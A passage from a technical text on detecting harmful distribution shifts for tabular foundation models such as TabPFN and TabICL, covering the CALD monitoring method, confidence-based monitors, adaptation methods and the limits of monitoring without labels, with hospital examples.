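A hospital can check which method suits it by holding out whole patients, not just some readings from each, and comparing the neural process with a Gaussian process fitted separately to each held-out patient. The better method may depend on what the predictions are for. On the hematocrit data, the neural process had the smaller error (2.594 against 2.768), but the Gaussian process had better-calibrated error bars (0.277 against 0.319).

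## Detecting a harmful shift after deployment

A hospital can test a model on held-out patients before deployment, but next year's patients may differ from all of them, and the outcomes that would expose a mistake may arrive months later or never. Some researchers would therefore run a separate test that compares new queries with past data, rather than rely on the model's own error bars. The case for doing so is strongest for PFNs, because their training tasks never include a shift between context and query.

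Nguyen and colleagues give an extreme example of such a shift, in which TabPFN had to predict the type of forest on a plot of land. When the context and the queries both came from elevations of 2,000 to 2,500 meters, TabPFN was right 90.4% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 6.9% for queries from above 3,000 meters, where different trees grow. A shift can also make the task easier. In a table of US census records from 1994, the context rows described men and the queries described women. Accuracy at predicting who had a high income rose from 82.0% to 91.4%, probably because fewer women had high incomes.

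### How much accuracy tabular models lose

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (July 2026), Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine pretrained models for tables, including several versions of TabPFN and TabICL. They used three data sets from TableShift, a benchmark that separates familiar test rows from shifted ones.

| Data set | What the model predicts | What changes in the shifted rows | Context rows | Loss under shift |
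|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood Lead | high lead level in a child's blood | household poverty | 11,807 | largest |
| HELOC | repayment of a home equity loan | share of borrowers who repay | 2,220 | moderate |
| Voting | turnout in US presidential elections | region (the South) | 37,548 | smallest |

The AUROC of the models' ordinary predictions fell by 0.003 to 0.060. Models that did better on familiar rows also tended to do better on shifted ones. The Voting data set was too large for two of the nine models.

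AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so these small losses don't rule out large errors in the predicted probabilities. If a rare disease becomes half as common and nothing else changes, a model's AUROC stays the same while its predicted probabilities become about twice as high as they should be. Similarly, a change in the share of borrowers who repay cannot by itself explain the drop in AUROC on HELOC. Something else about the borrowers must have changed, or the drop is partly chance. The familiar test set has only 278 rows, so an AUROC of 0.72 on it has a sampling error of about 0.03.

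Loza and colleagues also conclude that pretraining on real tables does not protect a model against shift. The comparison behind this conclusion is unreliable, because they count TabPFN as pretrained on real data, whereas Nguyen and colleagues describe its training data as synthetic.

Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, isolated context–query shift by altering only the queries. Each row listed the shares of different bacteria in a person's gut, and the models had to predict a disease. The researchers left the most informative species unchanged and, among the others, either removed common species, turned small shares into zeros, or replaced zeros with values seen in other people.

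All three changes made predictions worse on the six data sets, and replacing zeros worsened them the most. Extra zeros affected the pretrained models more than a random forest, which averages many decision trees. However, the researchers rescaled every altered row so that its shares again summed to 1. If the removed species made up half of a sample, a protected species' share would double, say from 2% to 4%. Part of the decline may therefore come from changes in the informative columns.

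A model can also do badly on one group even when its average score is high. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3.5 scored 79.8% on average within three US states, but 67.1% for the group with the lowest score. In transfers from one state to another, the average fell 1.5 points to 78.3%, and the lowest group score fell 2.8 points to 64.3%.

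### Training the decoder to change its answers

Disagreement between separately trained PFNs could serve as a warning, but few users can train a PFN on millions of synthetic data sets. CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), a method from Nguyen and colleagues, needs only one network. It briefly retrains the decoder, the last layers, which turn internal features into class probabilities.

CALD also needs an *anchor set*, which consists of labeled rows from the familiar distribution that are not in the context set. In the main experiments, the context had 1,024 rows, and the anchor set and each batch of queries had 128. The procedure has five steps:

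1. Let the PFN classify a batch of familiar queries, and record its answers.
2. Train the decoder for 50 steps to predict the anchors' true labels while moving probability away from the recorded answers.
3. Record the remaining log loss on the anchors, then restore the original decoder.
4. Repeat this with 50 familiar batches to find the usual range of the anchor loss.
5. Run the first three steps on a batch of new queries, and raise an alarm if the anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of that range.

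With anchor set $A$, query batch $B$, $C$ classes and recorded answers $\hat y(x)$, the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(x,y)\in A} -\log q(y \mid x) \;+\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\ \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \neq \hat y(x)} -\log q(c \mid x)$$

A low loss triggers the alarm because it means the decoder has changed its answers for the queries and still fits the anchors. It can do this when the queries' features are very different from the anchors'. Familiar queries have features similar to the anchors', so a decoder that changes its answers for them also gets worse on the anchors.

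Suppose the decoder is a logistic model with two features and a weight of 1 on each. An anchor patient has the features (1, 0) and has the disease. The model predicts disease with probability 0.73, for a loss of 0.31. A new patient with the same features gets the same prediction, and pushing that prediction toward "no disease" lowers the first weight. After one training step of size 1, which also fits the model to the anchor's label, the anchor loss rises to 0.46. If the new patient instead has the features (0, 1), the push affects only the second weight, and the anchor loss falls to 0.25.

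With 50 familiar batches, the threshold is roughly the third-lowest anchor loss. Another familiar batch's loss is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so it has a 3/51 (5.9%) chance of falling below the third-lowest loss.

The full procedure took 8.4 seconds per batch for TabPFN and 2.8 seconds for TabICL on a high-end GPU, while simpler monitors took less than a second. Training for 10 steps instead of 50 usually came close to the final AUROC.

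### Results on harmful and harmless shifts

Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 simpler monitors on 14 data sets. Seven were ordinary tables, and seven contained images or text that other networks had converted into rows of numbers. Unlike most tests with unfamiliar images, the comparison separated harmful shifts from harmless ones. They called a shift harmful if TabPFN's accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, as it did on seven of the 14 data sets. They set every monitor to give an alarm on about 5% of familiar batches.

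The table averages the published results for CALD and four of the simpler monitors. A good monitor has high values in both columns.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Probability of the predicted class | 95% | 45% |
| Overlap with the main directions of familiar features (GradOrth) | 76% | 64% |
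| Distance to the nearest context rows | 86% | 14% |
| Difference between feature distributions (MMD) | 94% | 17% |

The last two monitors respond to almost any change in the inputs, so they catch most harmful shifts but also raise many false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD offers the best trade-off. The results for the TabICL version support this, although it does only modestly better than tracking the probability of the predicted class. The TabPFN version does worse than tracking that probability.

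Nguyen and colleagues also report that CALD, using the better of its two versions for each data set, detected at least 99% of shifted batches on six of the seven harmful data sets. With TabPFN, CALD detected only 19% of batches of tissue images from a new hospital. Both versions detected 71% of batches when the context came from heart patients in Cleveland and the queries from patients in Hungary.

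The threshold for calling a shift harmful also depends on the number of test cases. The 4.8 points come from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, which gives a threshold of $\sqrt{\ln(20)/N}$ for $N$ test cases; Nguyen and colleagues used 1,280. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points on a table of bank marketing calls, where the context came from before the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 and the queries from after it. With 1,600 test cases, this drop would have counted as harmful, and CALD's frequent alarms on that table would have been correct.

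CALD's remaining false alarms have a more basic cause. Let $r$ be the factor by which a shift changes how common a given kind of case is. Nguyen and colleagues show that

$$\text{drop in accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(r - 1)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{the model is wrong}\}\big]$$

A shift in the inputs lowers accuracy only if it increases the share of cases that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of patients. If a shift doubles the share of these patients, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. If the shift instead doubles the share of a different 10%, all correctly classified, and reduces only the share of other correctly classified patients, accuracy stays at 90%. The inputs shift by the same amount in both cases, and without labels a monitor cannot detect which patients the model misclassifies.

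### The limits of the guarantees

Nguyen and colleagues prove that shifted queries lead to a lower anchor loss on average if the queries' features are close enough to perpendicular to the anchors' features, meaning that the cosine between them is below a certain bound. On the ten data sets they checked, the estimated cosine was at least 0.50 and the bound was at most 0.01, so the condition held on none of them.

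The theorem therefore does not explain CALD's results on these data sets. The researchers also measured the underlying mechanism directly and found that changing the answers interfered less with fitting the anchors when the queries had shifted on nine of the ten data sets.

A second result guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 7.0% with 50 familiar batches, but only if the user fixes all the settings in advance. The guarantee does not cover the main results, because the researchers chose the learning rate for each combination of data set and model after looking at both familiar and shifted batches.

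With one fixed learning rate, the average false-alarm rate was between 6.4% and 6.8% in four stress tests. CALD's AUROC fell by only 0.005 on average, but individual results changed much more. It fell from 0.996 to 0.769 for TabICL on a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs and rose from 0.675 to 0.999 for TabPFN on the tissue images. The guarantee covers only batches without a shift, so it does not limit alarms about harmless shifts.

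### Confidence as a second signal

To reduce false alarms on harmless shifts, Nguyen and colleagues added a test based on the model's own confidence. It estimates the drop in accuracy as the average probability the model gives to the true labels of familiar rows, minus the average probability it gives to its predicted classes on the new queries. If these averages are 0.85 and 0.70, the estimated drop is 15 percentage points. The combined monitor raises an alarm only if both tests do.

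The researchers tried this with TabPFN and a fixed learning rate. The table gives averages over seven harmless and eight harmful comparisons, which include the tissue images in two encodings.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD alone | 80% | 50% |
| Drop in confidence alone | 97% | 76% |
| Both together | 77% | 83% |

The drop in confidence did better than CALD in both columns. Combining the two made the monitor raise somewhat fewer alarms on harmless shifts but miss many more harmful ones. These results weaken the case against using the model's own probabilities. The probabilities were a good warning signal here when averaged over 128 queries and compared with labeled data, but this does not make them trustworthy for a single patient.

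Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident model would suppress correct alarms. The confidence test can also raise false alarms. On the bank data, it gave an alarm every time because confidence fell sharply, although accuracy fell by only 4.4 points.

### Adapting the model instead

If PFNs fail under context–query shift because their training tasks never include it, designers could add it to those tasks. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) does this for changes over time. Its synthetic tables come from structural causal models, systems of equations in which each variable depends on its causes. A second causal model changes the equations' parameters over time, so later rows follow somewhat different rules than earlier ones. The network can then learn how much weight to give old rows when it predicts new ones.

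Nguyen and colleagues tested this model on their benchmark. Its accuracy on shifted queries was 1.4 points lower than the standard TabPFN's on average, and 2.2 points lower on the harmful shifts. The largest loss was 8.0 points, when the context contained photographs and the queries were artworks. The model did better on only two of the eight harmful comparisons, and every shift that was harmful for the standard model remained harmful. On the forest data, accuracy rose from 6.9% to 10.6% for high elevations but fell from 90.4% to 77.7% for the familiar ones.

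The benchmark was a hard test for a model built for gradual change, because most of its shifts are abrupt differences between places or groups. The bank data are split by date but also involve a sudden change, and the two models' accuracy on their shifted queries differed by 0.1 points. Nguyen and colleagues argue that users cannot know in advance whether a new shift is the kind an adapted model was trained for, so they would still need a monitor.

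*CRUMB* (2026) selects the PFN's context without changing the PFN itself. It groups similar queries and gives each group the context rows whose distribution matches it best. Its lead over a rival selection method grew from 4.9% to 17.1% as the shift increased. The method needs all the queries in advance, so it does not suit a hospital where patients arrive one at a time. It also needs suitable rows to select from, and no selection of plots from below 2,500 meters is likely to match the forest above 3,000 meters.

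### What unlabeled queries cannot reveal

Suppose a hospital introduces a better treatment. The same kinds of patients arrive as before, but more of them recover, so a model that uses old patients as context predicts too many deaths. A monitor that uses the new patients' records but not their outcomes cannot detect this.

A monitor without new labels receives only the old labeled data and the new queries. If the queries have the same distribution as before, everything the monitor receives has the same distribution whether or not the outcomes have changed, so the probability of an alarm is also the same. A monitor that gives false alarms 5% of the time will therefore detect the change 5% of the time, which is no better than giving alarms at random.

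Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this by reassigning the true labels of the queries without changing the queries. TabPFN's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points on ten data sets. On nine of them, CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without the shift. On the tenth, the forest data, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because the sampling procedure had slightly changed the queries.

A change in class proportions can be detected without labels because it usually changes the mix of queries. When only the proportions changed, CALD had an AUROC of at least 0.92 on seven of the ten data sets. It missed the change on the bank data and on a table of diabetes patients, where the classes have similar features.

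A few labels can reveal a large change in outcomes. Suppose a model's accuracy has been 90%, and the hospital learns the true outcomes for a random sample of new patients. The hospital raises an alarm if the model makes at least five errors in 20 cases, or at least 16 in 100. The table gives the probability of an alarm, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| New accuracy | 20 labels | 100 labels |
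|---|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 4% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% | 87% |
| 70% | 76% | over 99% |
| 40% | over 99% | over 99% |

Twenty labels would almost certainly have been enough to detect any of the drops in the relabeling experiment, but detecting a drop of ten points takes closer to 100 labels. The sample has to be random, because if the hospital learns the outcomes only of patients who return with complications, it will overestimate the error rate.

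When a model predicts a number with an error bar, a single outcome can be enough to reveal a harmful shift. In the parabola example, the true value was 90 standard deviations from the prediction. An alarm based on unlabeled queries can help a hospital decide when to collect more outcomes, but the hospital should also check some outcomes at regular intervals, because a new treatment may change them without ever triggering that alarm.
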